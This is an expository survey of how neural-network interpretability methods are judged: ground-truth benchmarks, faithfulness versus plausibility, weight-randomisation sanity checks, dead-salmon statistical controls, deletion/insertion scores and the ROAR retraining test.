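# Judging interpretability methods: ground truth, causal tests and proxy scores

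## What would show that an explanation of a network's decision is correct?

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that tries to explain what neural networks have learned and why they produce their outputs. An interpretability method takes a trained network and returns an explanation of its behaviour or internal workings, such as a heat map over a photograph or a sentence of English. People act on these explanations. A hospital may drop a diagnostic system because of one, and an AI developer may cite one in a safety report. But for nearly every network in use, nobody knows the true reason for a decision independently of these methods. Researchers have therefore graded the methods mostly by substitute scores, and they disagree about how much those scores show.

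### Why the weights do not explain the decision

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and it computes its output in layers. The first layer receives the input as a list of numbers (for a photograph, the brightness of each pixel), multiplies and adds them according to its weights, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes the result to the next layer. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, write this as a recursion. The input is a₀ = x, the first layer computes a₁ = f₁(a₀), the second computes a₂ = f₂(a₁), and so on until the last layer, whose values are the output. The values inside the network are called activations. They change with the input, whereas the weights normally stay fixed after training.

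Training sets a network's weights. A program runs the network on many examples, measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". For example, nobody writes down a rule for recognising a cat.

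In this literature, a "decision" is any output that someone wants explained, such as the label "cat" or a language model's next word, refusal of a request, or coding mistake. The term does not imply that the network deliberates.

Anyone who has a network's weights can recompute its decision exactly, so in one sense they already have a complete account of it. In a forum post called "The Ground Truth Problem", interpretability researcher Jessica Rumbelow puts that account at one end of a scale, since it is perfectly precise but no human can read it. At the other end is a statement like "this model classifies cats", which anyone can read but which contains almost no information. A useful explanation lies between the two and has to leave out most of the arithmetic, so we need to check whether it kept the parts that mattered.

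Examining the network's parts one at a time does not solve this problem. Barez and colleagues describe studies in which a single neuron, one of the units that make up a layer, responded strongly to several concepts that a person would consider unrelated. Checking the outputs is not enough either. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that two models can behave identically while one computes its answers soundly and the other relies on a brittle shortcut.

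### Four kinds of explanation

A feature attribution gives each part of the input a number for its importance to the output. For an image, the numbers form a heat map, often called a saliency map; for a text, they attach to words. Methods differ in how they define importance. The plain gradient method measures how much the output would change if a pixel changed by a tiny amount, while SHAP, a method from game theory, treats the parts of the input as players and divides the output among them. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, observe that each number describes a mathematical property of the network, and that calling this property "importance" needs separate justification. Barez and colleagues and *AttributionLab* (2023) both note that the methods also disagree on the same prediction. Even a correct attribution doesn't show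 how the network used the parts it highlights.

Some explanations describe a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections that is said to carry out a behaviour. For example, if a language model completes a sentence with the right person's name, the circuit might consist of a few attention heads, components that move information from one word's position to another. The explanation might claim that some of these heads find the earlier names and others copy the right one forward. Researchers test such claims by intervention, which means deliberately changing the network's input or internal values to see what else changes. The most common intervention is ablation, which removes a component's contribution by replacing its value. If ablating the circuit destroys the behaviour, the circuit had some effect on it, at least for the prompts tested.

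A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained on the activations of the network being studied. It converts a list of N activation values into a longer list of M values, nearly all of them zero for any one input, and rebuilds the original list from these. The result is a ≈ h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + … + h_M d_M, where a is the original list, the coefficients h are the M values, and the vectors d form a fixed dictionary. Each dictionary entry is a candidate feature, and the largest dictionaries hold millions. Researchers name a feature by reading the passages on which it is active, and hope the name describes a concept the network uses. As Joshi and colleagues stress, a name that predicts when a feature will be active does not yet establish what the network does with it.

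The remaining kind of explanation is an account in words. Many language models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer, and a user can also ask a model afterwards why it answered as it did. Other accounts come from a separate model trained to turn activations into English. Models can easily produce fluent explanations for any decision, so *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) calls for a test that the explanation cannot influence and could fail.

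### A cat classifier and an adding machine

Rumbelow illustrates the general problem using a network that recognises cats. Suppose one interpretability method indicates that the network has learned to use ears and whiskers, and another indicates eyes and tails. Both explanations are easy to understand and name things that cats have. The network's accuracy can't show which is correct, because it could be the same either way. The network could also be using all four parts, or a background object such as a sofa.

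Rumbelow considers two ways to choose between conflicting explanations and finds neither sufficient. The first is to run sanity checks, which can eliminate plainly broken methods. For instance, if a method returns the same heat map after someone replaces the network's weights with random ones, the map cannot depend on anything the network learned. But two methods can pass every such check and still give different explanations of the same decision. The second is to pick the explanation that looks most sensible. This is common, but Rumbelow thinks it is a terrible basis for choosing because it is not objective.

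Examining a network's internals can leave the same uncertainty. Lee and colleagues imagine a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish as the masculine *el doctor*, and a neuron whose activity produces the masculine word. Knowing the neuron's effect on the output doesn't settle what it represents. In the toy training data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, so the neuron might represent "doctor", which would suggest a biased model, or "male", which would not. No sentence in the training data can distinguish these readings, but one about a male nurse could.

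Rumbelow's post replaces the network with a model that only adds up its inputs, so the correct explanation is known. If the three inputs are 2, 5 and −1, the output is 6, and the inputs' contributions are 2, 5 and −1, which sum to the output. Setting any one input to zero changes the output by exactly that input's value. Without the 2 the total falls to 4, without the 5 it falls to 1, and without the −1 it rises to 7. The order of removal makes no difference. An attribution method can therefore be checked without anyone judging which explanation looks better. A method that returns 2, 5 and −1 is right, and one that returns 3, 3 and 0 is wrong, even though its numbers also sum to 6.

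Even in this small example, whether an explanation is correct depends on the question it is meant to answer. The gradient method returns 1, 1 and 1, because raising any input by one raises the total by one. These values correctly measure the output's sensitivity to each input, but not how much each input contributed to it. Contribution also depends on a point of comparison. The figures above compare each input with zero. Comparing each with 1 instead gives contributions of 1, 4 and −2, which add up to the difference between the actual output of 6 and the output of 3 that the model gives when every input is 1.

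Attribution is also unusually easy when a model only adds its inputs, because each input contributes a separate amount to the output. If a model multiplies 2 by 5, setting either input to zero removes the entire 10, so the test doesn't reveal individual shares. Trained networks contain many such interactions. Failing on the adding model therefore counts heavily against a method, but passing shows very little about how well it would work on a trained network.

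### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's *plausibility*, how convincing it is to people, from its *faithfulness*, how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. In the cat example, the explanation that cites ears and whiskers is plausible, but it is faithful only if the network used those features to reach its decision.

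An explanation can be plausible or faithful without being both. A text generator trained on human-written explanations will produce plausible ones, but they may not describe the model whose decision they accompany. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes that the explanation reflects how the model reached its prediction. If the explanation is convincing but false, the judge may be worse off than with none. They also doubt that faithfulness is all-or-nothing. Any readable explanation approximates the model and so loses information, so a determined critic can always find an input on which the explanation and the model disagree. They ask for a graded measure that would let researchers call a method faithful enough for a given task or range of inputs.

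How to obtain that measure is much less clear. Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions beneath the tests in use at the time:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently of the rest.

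They report these assumptions as the field's working definitions without endorsing them, with good reason. Lee and colleagues' point that different mechanisms can produce identical behaviour contradicts the first assumption. The last assumption holds exactly for the adding model but fails when a model multiplies.

Later work has not converged on one test. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, says the difficulty arises because nobody can observe the decision process directly, so researchers use different proxies whose results vary with the task and the model. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) compares three ways of measuring faithfulness and shows that no two of them always rank explanations in the same order. Circuit researchers also use "faithfulness" as the name of one particular score.

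### Three grades of ground truth

Ground truth is an answer known independently of the method under test. In the adding model, the whole computation is known. Researchers usually know less about real networks, so it helps to distinguish three grades of ground truth.

The strongest grade is a *known mechanism*, where researchers know the entire computation because they wrote it or constrained it. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns short human-readable programs into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. One of its programs computes, at each position in a string of letters, what fraction of the letters so far are "x". For the string x, a, c, x, the results are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. In the compiled network, one layer marks each letter as an x or not, and a later attention layer averages the marks. Because the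 compiler determines where each step happens, an interpretability method that places the averaging elsewhere is wrong. However, compiled networks are quite unlike trained ones, since most of their weights and activations are zero. *InterpBench* (2024) addresses this by providing transformers that follow a known circuit but have weights closer to those of naturally trained ones.

*Known reliance* is the middle grade, where researchers know that the network uses, or cannot use, a certain feature, but not how it computes with it. Zhou and colleagues explain their procedure with X-ray images and a watermark. They reassign the labels at random, keeping each with probability r and flipping it otherwise, then stamp the watermark on the images now labelled positive. They reassign the labels because a network trained on the original ones could ignore the watermark and detect cancer from the tumours.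 With the new labels, a network that ignores the watermark cannot be expected to score above the larger of r and 1 − r, which is 50 per cent when r = 0.5. A network that then scores close to 100 per cent on a reasonably large test set must be using the watermark, and a heat map that points mainly to the lungs is wrong.

The weakest grade is *known behaviour*, where researchers know what the network does, or would do if the input changed, but not how. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) describe a coding error by Gemma, a language model from Google, and a proposed explanation that misleading parameter names in the code caused it. Anyone can test a consequence of this explanation by renaming the parameters, running the model again many times (they collect 30 responses per prompt), and counting how often the error occurs. The count is ground truth about a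 counterfactual, which is what the network would have done if something had been different. Karvonen and colleagues do not treat the explanation itself as ground truth. Another language model wrote it, and it may be incomplete or partly wrong.

The grades of ground truth are easy to confuse in *Pando* (2026), which trains models to answer according to a known decision tree, a fixed sequence of simple tests that ends in an answer. The tree gives the right prediction for every input, so the behavioural ground truth is exact. But training did not dictate how the weights implement the tree, and a model could reach the same answers another way. Inference is safe only from a stronger grade to a weaker one. Someone who knows the whole mechanism can work out what the network relies on and how it will behave, but even a perfect record of behaviour fits many mechanisms.

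### Two meanings of "proxy"

A *proxy score* is a number used in place of ground truth when none is available. One proxy score for the quality of an attribution is the drop in a classifier's output after deleting the pixels the attribution ranked highest. For a sparse autoencoder, the usual proxy score is reconstruction error, the gap between the original activations and the rebuilt ones.

A *proxy task* is a practical task on today's models that stands in for a larger goal. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* uses the term this way. In one of its examples, some researchers train a hidden goal into a model, and others who do not know the goal try to find it. This task stands in for something like the ability to uncover hidden goals in far more capable future models. The first group knows which goal it planted, so it can check whether the others found it.

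Someone can therefore consistently reject some proxies and recommend others. The Google DeepMind team, for example, regrets having measured its work on sparse autoencoders by reconstruction error and sparsity, and wants to use proxy tasks instead.

### The main positions

Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers test every new attribution method on cases where the ground truth is known before anyone deploys it. Lindner and colleagues offer compiled networks for the same kind of test on methods meant to recover a network's computation.

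Joshi and colleagues propose matching each claim to the causal evidence behind it. If activations at some layer predict whether a language model will refuse a request, that shows only that the layer contains information about refusal. If replacing those activations changes how often the model refuses, that supports a claim about the effect of this intervention on the tested prompts. A claim about what would have happened on one particular prompt under a change nobody made requires still more evidence.

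Some researchers doubt that there is a single true explanation. Joshi and colleagues hold that evidence narrows the possible explanations to a class that fit it equally well, and Barez and colleagues list how interpretation relates to truth among the field's open problems.

Other researchers emphasize prediction. Karvonen and colleagues consider an explanation good if it helps someone predict what the model will do on related inputs. Lee and colleagues want interpretability claims to be falsifiable and reproducible as well as predictive.

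Google DeepMind's interpretability team would judge methods by what they achieve on proxy tasks, even when the aim is to reverse-engineer a whole network. The team accepts a partial understanding if the task gets done.

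## Can an explanation be judged by whether it convinces people?

At first, researchers judged heat maps mostly by looking at them. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) observes that researchers were often guided by visual appeal when inventing new methods. According to *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2022), papers usually made their case with a few example explanations, and in early human studies, researchers asked participants which explanation seemed more reasonable or which model they found more trustworthy.

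Inspecting a map by eye measures its plausibility, because viewers compare the map with their own reasons for calling the picture a dog. Inspection was still an understandable place to start, since anyone can see where the dog is in a photograph and nobody knows in advance which pixels the network used. A map that highlights an empty corner also looks broken.

The reasons people find convincing may not be the ones the network uses. Suppose a network learns to recognise cows from photographs in which nearly every cow stands on grass, and it comes to rely on the grass. A correct heat map of its decisions highlights the grass, not the cow, which most people would take for a fault in the method. A map that outlined the cow would look much better, but it would hide that the network may well fail on a cow on a beach.

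### Comparing heat maps with masks drawn by experts

In a more systematic version of the same test, experts mark the relevant part of each image, and researchers measure how well the heat map overlaps with that mark, called a mask. Baniecki, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2023), in *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth*, discuss one such benchmark, for which radiologists drew masks on chest X-rays. The benchmark's makers found that popular heat-map methods located disease poorly and concluded that doctors cannot rely on them. Baniecki and colleagues object that the low scores may be due to the networks rather than the methods.

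To show this, they trained a network to detect lung conditions and then made two more versions of it. One had an extra term in its training objective that pulled the heat map into the radiologists' masks, and the other had a term that pushed it out. All the heat maps came from Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse map from the network's last convolutional layer. The hit rate below is the share of X-rays on which the map's strongest point falls inside the mask. AUC measures how well the network separates patients with the condition from those without it (1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing).

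| Version of the network | Collapsed lung tissue: AUC | Hit rate | Enlarged central chest: AUC | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| Maps pulled into the masks | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Maps pushed out of the masks | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.87 | 0.00 |

Every row uses the same explanation method, and the two altered networks are about equally accurate, yet the hit rate for the second condition goes from 0.93 to zero. On a benchmark that used only one of these networks, Grad-CAM would have scored well or badly depending on which network was chosen.

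The extra training acted directly on the maps, so it may have changed which parts of the X-ray the network relies on, or it may have changed the maps while leaving that reliance much the same. Either way, the hit rate evaluates the network and the method together. Baniecki and colleagues also cite work in which networks and human annotators relied on different features of the same medical images, so there is little reason to expect a correct map to match a radiologist's mask. Comparing the two still makes sense for someone who already trusts the method and wants to know whether the network uses the right region.

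### Measuring what people can do with an explanation

Researchers can also give people a task and count their correct answers, instead of asking what they think of the explanation. Kim and colleagues ran 19 such studies with a total of 950 participants. They tested two kinds of heat map, Grad-CAM and BagNet, and two networks that justify a prediction by pointing to similar patches in earlier images. Many of the images showed birds, and the researchers usually hid the class names so that participants could not rely on what they already knew.

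In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. With Grad-CAM on the bird images, they accepted wrong predictions almost as often as correct ones (67.2 per cent compared with 72.4 per cent). With the other three methods, they accepted between 53.6 and 62.8 per cent of the wrong predictions.

In a harder task, participants saw four possible predictions for one image, each with its own explanation, and had to choose the correct one. With Grad-CAM explanations of bird images, they chose correctly 71.2 per cent of the time when the network's own prediction was right. When it was wrong, which is when a user most needs help, they chose correctly only 26.4 per cent of the time, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

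A low score in such a study doesn't prove an explanation wrong, because people can find a faithful explanation hard to read. BagNet, for example, computes a heat map for each class, sums the values in each map and predicts the class with the highest total, so the maps are part of the computation itself. Participants only had to find the most strongly coloured of four maps to identify the network's prediction. On birds, they did this 50.4 per cent of the time when the network was right and 30.0 per cent when it was wrong, probably because the four maps looked so alike.

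*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested attribution methods on 1,150 people in three realistic scenarios and found that the benefit varied widely between scenarios. Neither project could control how correct the explanations were, because the true answer was mostly unknown. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by simulating both the data and the classifier. Its 200 participants looked at graphs of a quantity over time, with a highlighted stretch that supposedly determined the AI's choice between class A and class B. The highlight overlapped with the true stretch by 100, 85, 70 or 55 per cent, depending on the group. Participants practised on 20 graphs with feedback, then predicted the AI's choice on 20 more without feedback.

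Participants' predictions were less accurate when explanations were 70 or 55 per cent correct than when they were fully correct, with no further loss between 70 and 55. The comparison between 85 and 100 per cent was inconclusive. Even with fully correct explanations, only some participants predicted well, and some of those who did described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used. Baer and colleagues also asked people to rate the explanations and their own understanding. These ratings tracked performance only in the group whose explanations were fully correct. This is a serious problem for using such ratings to test whether an explanation is correct, because they were informative only when it was. The analysis behind this result was exploratory, though, and needs repeating.

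Some of the benefit people report may come from receiving any explanation at all. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) tests this by comparing useful explanations with "placebic" ones, which have the form of an explanation but no content. People solving chess puzzles did significantly better on tests after receiving the useful kind. This control separates the effect of an explanation's content from the reassurance of getting one. But an explanation that is only roughly right can still help a user, so these studies are a better guide to usefulness than to faithfulness.

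### Scrambling the network's weights

Adebayo and colleagues left human judgement out and asked a much more modest question, which was whether a heat map depends on what the network has learned. Their main test works as follows:

1. Take a trained network and compute the heat map for an image. One of their examples is a photograph of a junco, a small bird, given to the image classifier Inception v3.
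2. Replace the weights of the top layer, the one nearest the output, with random numbers, and compute the map again for the same photograph.
3. Randomise the next block of layers as well, recompute, and carry on downwards until no learned weights remain. For Inception v3 this takes 17 rounds.
4. Compare each new map with the original. One measure is rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps put the pixels in the same order of importance and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

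For a model that computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient method returns the weights (w₁, w₂), so randomizing the weights changes the explanation and the method passes the test.

In a second test, the researchers randomly shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised over 95 per cent of them, although it could only guess on new images. They then compared its maps with those from a network trained on the true labels. If, for example, training a network on CT scans with random diagnoses left the explanations unchanged, they could not have been about the relationship between a scan and its diagnosis.

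The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Guided Backpropagation computes the gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network, and Guided Grad-CAM combines this method with Grad-CAM. Their maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. The maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network. Edges tend to fall on the object in the picture, so the maps highlight what the viewer expects.

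Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from a blank image to the photograph, then multiplies the average by the difference between the two images. The bird's outline stayed visible after many rounds of randomisation, and the rank correlation stayed high if the researchers ignored whether each pixel counted for or against the class. When they included the signs, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. The multiplication explains the outline, because a picture of a bird multiplied by random numbers still looks something like a bird.

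### Objections to the randomisation test

Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about: Local Explanation Methods*, had already responded to the treatment of integrated gradients in an earlier version of the work, which used images of handwritten digits. About 80 per cent of the pixels in such an image are black, and integrated gradients with a black starting image always gives black pixels a score of zero. Two maps therefore agree on most pixels whatever the network does. When Sundararajan and Taly dropped the black pixels, the correlation fell to about 0.4, roughly what they got by multiplying the same digit by two unrelated sets of random numbers. When they restored the signs and changed nothing else, it fell to zero. They added that this does not show the method is trustworthy. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports a similar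 drop on Inception, right after the last layer is randomised.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that a sound method can fail the original test because of the images used. If a picture contains only a digit, the map for a random network may highlight the digit, as a correct map for the trained network would, so the two maps match. Yona and Greenfeld built tasks without this problem. In one, each image joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. The plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation both highlighted the whole image for random networks, but correctly highlighted only the espresso for the trained network. Guided Backpropagation, which had failed the original test, therefore passed this one.

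The objection in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) is more serious for anyone who wants to rank methods with the test. The paper proves that maps of pure noise score close to the best possible on a common similarity measure, because fresh noise never resembles the previous map. This gives methods with noisy maps, including the plain gradient, an unfair advantage.

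A good method's map also should not change completely, because randomising from the top leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test. The network can be written as g(φ(x)), where φ is the untouched lower part and g is the randomised upper part. If φ does not respond to a pixel, no choice of g can make the output depend on it, so a faithful map has to mark that pixel as irrelevant both before and after randomisation. Binder and colleagues also found that Guided Backpropagation beat the plain gradient on tests that blur parts of the image and measure the effect on the prediction, the opposite of their ranking in the randomisation test.

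These critics dispute whether a given failure shows that a method ignores the network, and whether the size of the change means anything. None of them defends a method that truly does ignore it. I think Guided Backpropagation's earlier failure still matters despite its success on the espresso images. Its maps can apparently be informative on some tasks and nearly independent of the weights on others, and a user with an ordinary photograph can't easily tell which case applies.

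### Dead salmons

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis at the time found spots in the salmon's brain that predicted the emotional content. It ran a separate statistical test on each of many small volumes of tissue, and without a correction for the number of tests, some will pass by chance.

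*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses "dead salmon" for any case in which a full analysis produces an explanation of a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. The paper collects reports of plausible findings on random networks, obtained with heat maps, sparse autoencoders, circuit searches, methods that match a network to a proposed algorithm, and probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property from a network's activations.

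The paper's own experiments concern probes. In one, the researchers trained them to tell positive from negative film reviews using the activations of BERT, an early language model from Google, and did the same for 100 copies of BERT with random weights. If k of the B random copies score at least as well as the trained network, the p-value is (1 + k)/(B + 1), so with 100 copies it cannot go below about 0.01. The probes on the trained network beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but this test could not distinguish them from probes on the random copies at any layer. Probes can do well on a random network because it still gives different words different activations, and the probe itself can learn which words go with positive reviews.

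Some findings survive this control. In BERT's middle layers, probes for parts of speech still do better on the trained model than on the random copies. In another language model, probes for the latitude and longitude of named places already worked fairly well on the word representations that enter the first layer. But by the final layers, they did clearly better on the trained network than on copies whose later layers were random, which is evidence that the trained later layers had learned something about geography.

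*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* goes on to propose that researchers treat every explanation as a statistical estimate. On this view an explanation e is a simplified model that answers questions about the network, such as what the output would be if a certain activation had a different value. Researchers first state which questions matter, what forms of explanation they allow, and how they measure error. The score of an explanation is then

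L(e) = the average, over questions q, of the error between the network's answer to q and e's answer to q.

Researchers can only try some questions on some inputs, so the explanation with the lowest measured error is an estimate, and they should report its uncertainty as they would for a clinical trial. They should also test it against specific alternatives. They can randomise all the weights or a single block, shuffle the labels, or use a partly trained copy of the network, and each comparison rules out something different. This often takes little compute, since 20 random copies are enough for a p-value below 0.05.

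The paper disputes the objection that better methods will make all this unnecessary. It argues that many of the improvements so far, such as random baselines and limits on probe complexity, were themselves statistical remedies that researchers introduced one at a time. It also concedes that beating a random network is an easy test to pass, and that better statistics cannot help where several incompatible explanations fit the network equally well.

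### When two methods both pass

Controls of this kind can rule out a heat-map method even when no one knows the correct explanation. They can also rule out a probe as evidence that training put the information in the network, if the probe does no better on a trained network than on random ones.

Passing the original randomisation test gives much less guidance than failing it. The plain gradient produces scattered pixels and Grad-CAM produces a coarse blob, yet both pass. Pure noise would pass too. As in Rumbelow's cat example, we need evidence about what the particular network does with the highlighted features to choose between two methods that pass.

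## Does removing parts of the input show what the network relied on?

If a network recognised a goldfish from certain pixels, hiding those pixels should make it less confident that the picture shows a goldfish. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) used this idea in *RISE* to define two scores for heat maps, deletion and insertion. They wanted an alternative to comparing maps with regions that people had marked, because that comparison can count a correct map as wrong.

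The deletion score works as follows:

1. Use the heat map to rank the pixels from most to least important.
2. Replace the top-ranked pixels with a constant value such as grey, run the network on the altered image, and record the probability it gives to the original class.
3. Replace the next pixels in the ranking and record the probability again, until nothing of the original image remains.
4. Plot the probability against the fraction of pixels removed, and take the area under the curve.

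A small area is good because it means the probability collapsed early. Insertion instead starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the most important pixels first, so a large area is good. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, write the insertion score for an input with d parts as (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_d)/d, where cᵢ measures how closely the network's output matches its original output when only the top i parts are present. These scores are still so common that Møller and colleagues train a network to produce heat maps that optimise them directly. The same procedure works on text. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) removes 5 per cent of the words or word fragments at a time and measures how likely the predicted class is to change.

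Petsiuk and colleagues call deletion and insertion "causal metrics". The name is reasonable, since the procedure changes the input and observes the effect without relying on anyone's opinion of the map. A map that highlights the grass behind a cow gets full credit if the network depends on the grass. Each point on the curve is also ground truth of the weakest grade, known behaviour, because it records what the network does with that altered image. It is harder to infer from those points what the network relied on in the original image.

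### A model that needs A or B

Zhou and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model that outputs 1 if feature A or feature B is present, and 0 otherwise. When both are present, deleting either one leaves the output at 1 because the other is still there, so each scores 0 when deleted alone. But deleting both takes the output to 0, so they can't both be irrelevant. Deleting them in sequence doesn't help, because the first one deleted still scores 0 and the second is assigned the entire change in output.

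The Shapley value, on which SHAP is based, credits both features equally. A part's Shapley value is the average rise in the output when that part is added, taken over every order in which the parts could be added to an empty input. If A is added first, it raises the output from 0 to 1 and B then adds nothing; the reverse happens if B is added first. Each feature therefore gets (1 + 0)/2 = 1/2, and the two values sum to the difference between the output with both features and with neither.

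Whether 1/2 is the right answer for A depends on the question. The output would change by 0 if we removed only A, and A alone would raise it by 1. One half is A's share if we have to divide the credit. Shapley values also can't distinguish this model from one that needs both A and B. In that model, the second feature to arrive always adds the whole 1, so each feature again gets 1/2. Deleting only A would distinguish the two models, because the first model's output would stay the same and the second's would fall from 1 to 0.

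None of these numbers describes the computation inside the model. One program could look for A and stop when it finds it, without reading B. Another could count how many of the two are present and check whether the count is above zero. Both programs give the same output for every input, so distinguishing them requires changing internal values, not just the input. "What the network relied on" could mean any of these things, and a score can be correct only for a meaning the researcher has specified.

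Deletion and insertion also measure different things. Suppose we add a third feature, C, which the A-or-B model ignores. The table shows the model's output after each step for three possible rankings. Each ranking's score is its average output.

| Ranking | Outputs during deletion | Deletion score (lower is better) | Outputs during insertion | Insertion score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
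| A, B, C | 1, 0, 0 | 1/3 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| A, C, B | 1, 1, 0 | 2/3 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| C, A, B | 1, 1, 0 | 2/3 | 0, 1, 1 | 2/3 |

Deletion gives the same score whether the irrelevant feature, C, comes first or second. Insertion penalises C for coming first, but not for coming between A and B, because A was already enough.

According to Møller and colleagues, a single ranking is adequate for insertion only if the best set of n parts is always contained in the best set of n + 1 parts. The ranking with the highest insertion score then gives the best set of every size. Interactions between parts can violate this condition. In a different model, C alone might produce an output of 0.6, while A and B produce 1 together but nothing separately. The best single part is C and the best pair is A and B, so no single ranking can give both.

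### Images unlike the training data

A photograph with grey patches over it is unlike anything in a normal training set, so the network's output may fall because the patches hid something important or just because the image is strange. Petsiuk and colleagues noticed a version of this problem when restoring pixels to a blank canvas. If the first pixels happen to form an oval, the network may classify the image as a balloon. They used a blurred canvas for insertion to reduce this risk, but kept constant values for deletion because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings.

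Hooker, Erhan and colleagues measured how large the effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). Their network correctly classified 76.68 per cent of unaltered photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection. When they replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent. But new networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53 per cent. The remaining pixels held most of the information needed to classify the photographs, but the original network couldn't use it.

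The choice of replacement value can also change which attribution method ranks best. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, compared more than 15 methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs and found that the deletion ranking changed substantially with the replacement. They prove that this happens even in linear models. Suppose a model has weights 1 and 5 and inputs 10 and 1, so its output is 10 + 5 = 15. Setting the first input to zero changes the output by 10 and setting the second to zero changes it by 5, so the first looks more important. Adding the same amount of noise to each input instead makes the second look more important, because it changes the output five times as much. Picard and colleagues show that integrated gradients is among the optimal methods when the replacement is zero, and that the plain gradient is optimal when it is uniform noise.

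Insertion rankings were more stable than deletion rankings across the 11 replacements that Picard and colleagues tried, but the reason is worrying. About 80 per cent of the insertion score came from images far from the training data, whereas 80 per cent of the deletion score came from images closer to it. Insertion starts with an unfamiliar image, so it favours whichever method restores a familiar one fastest. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) recommends deletion over insertion for similar reasons, and notes that insertion favours heat maps that are more spread out.

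A good replacement would remove the information in a region and still leave a normal-looking image. Picard and colleagues found that existing replacements trade one goal against the other, and that filling the gap with a generative model did not solve the problem. For most replacements, the network made confident predictions about images made entirely of the replacement. Picard and colleagues propose generating, for each network, a replacement image that produces no activation in that network's second-to-last layer. This improves the trade-off, but the score still depends on how the image is altered. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) makes the general point that a high insertion score shows that the retained pixels are sufficient along one specific sequence of altered images.

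### Removing and retraining

Hooker and colleagues proposed to make the altered images familiar by training new networks on them. Their test, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), has four steps:

1. Compute a heat map for every image in the training and test sets.
2. Replace the top-ranked pixels in each image, for example the top 30 per cent, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
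4. Repeat with other percentages, training five networks each time to average out chance differences.

A larger fall in accuracy means a better heat map. Hooker and colleagues first checked the procedure on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label. They used the worst possible ranking, which listed the 12 useless features as most important. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as though the ranking were good, but with retraining it did not fall until 75 per cent of the features were gone and the useful ones began to be removed.

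They then tested 18 variants of attribution methods on three collections of photographs, which required 540 altered datasets. The plain gradient, integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation all did worse than a random ranking of the pixels, and no better than an edge detector. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps from 15 noisy copies of an image, also failed to beat the random ranking. SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the values before averaging, and VarGrad, which takes their variance, did far better. The result was striking in 2018 because the methods that failed were widely used and had looked effective without retraining.

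Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is a different network, but argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. Zhou and colleagues describe how the test can go wrong when accuracy doesn't fall. Suppose the original network uses only feature x₁, and a second feature, x₂, predicts the label equally well. An attribution method correctly identifies x₁, the researchers remove it, and the new network learns to use x₂. Accuracy stays the same, so the correct explanation fails the ROAR test. Hooker and colleagues suggest removing more and more features and looking for a sudden drop in accuracy when the last redundant one is removed. That could show that x₁ and x₂ are interchangeable in the data, but not which one the original network used.

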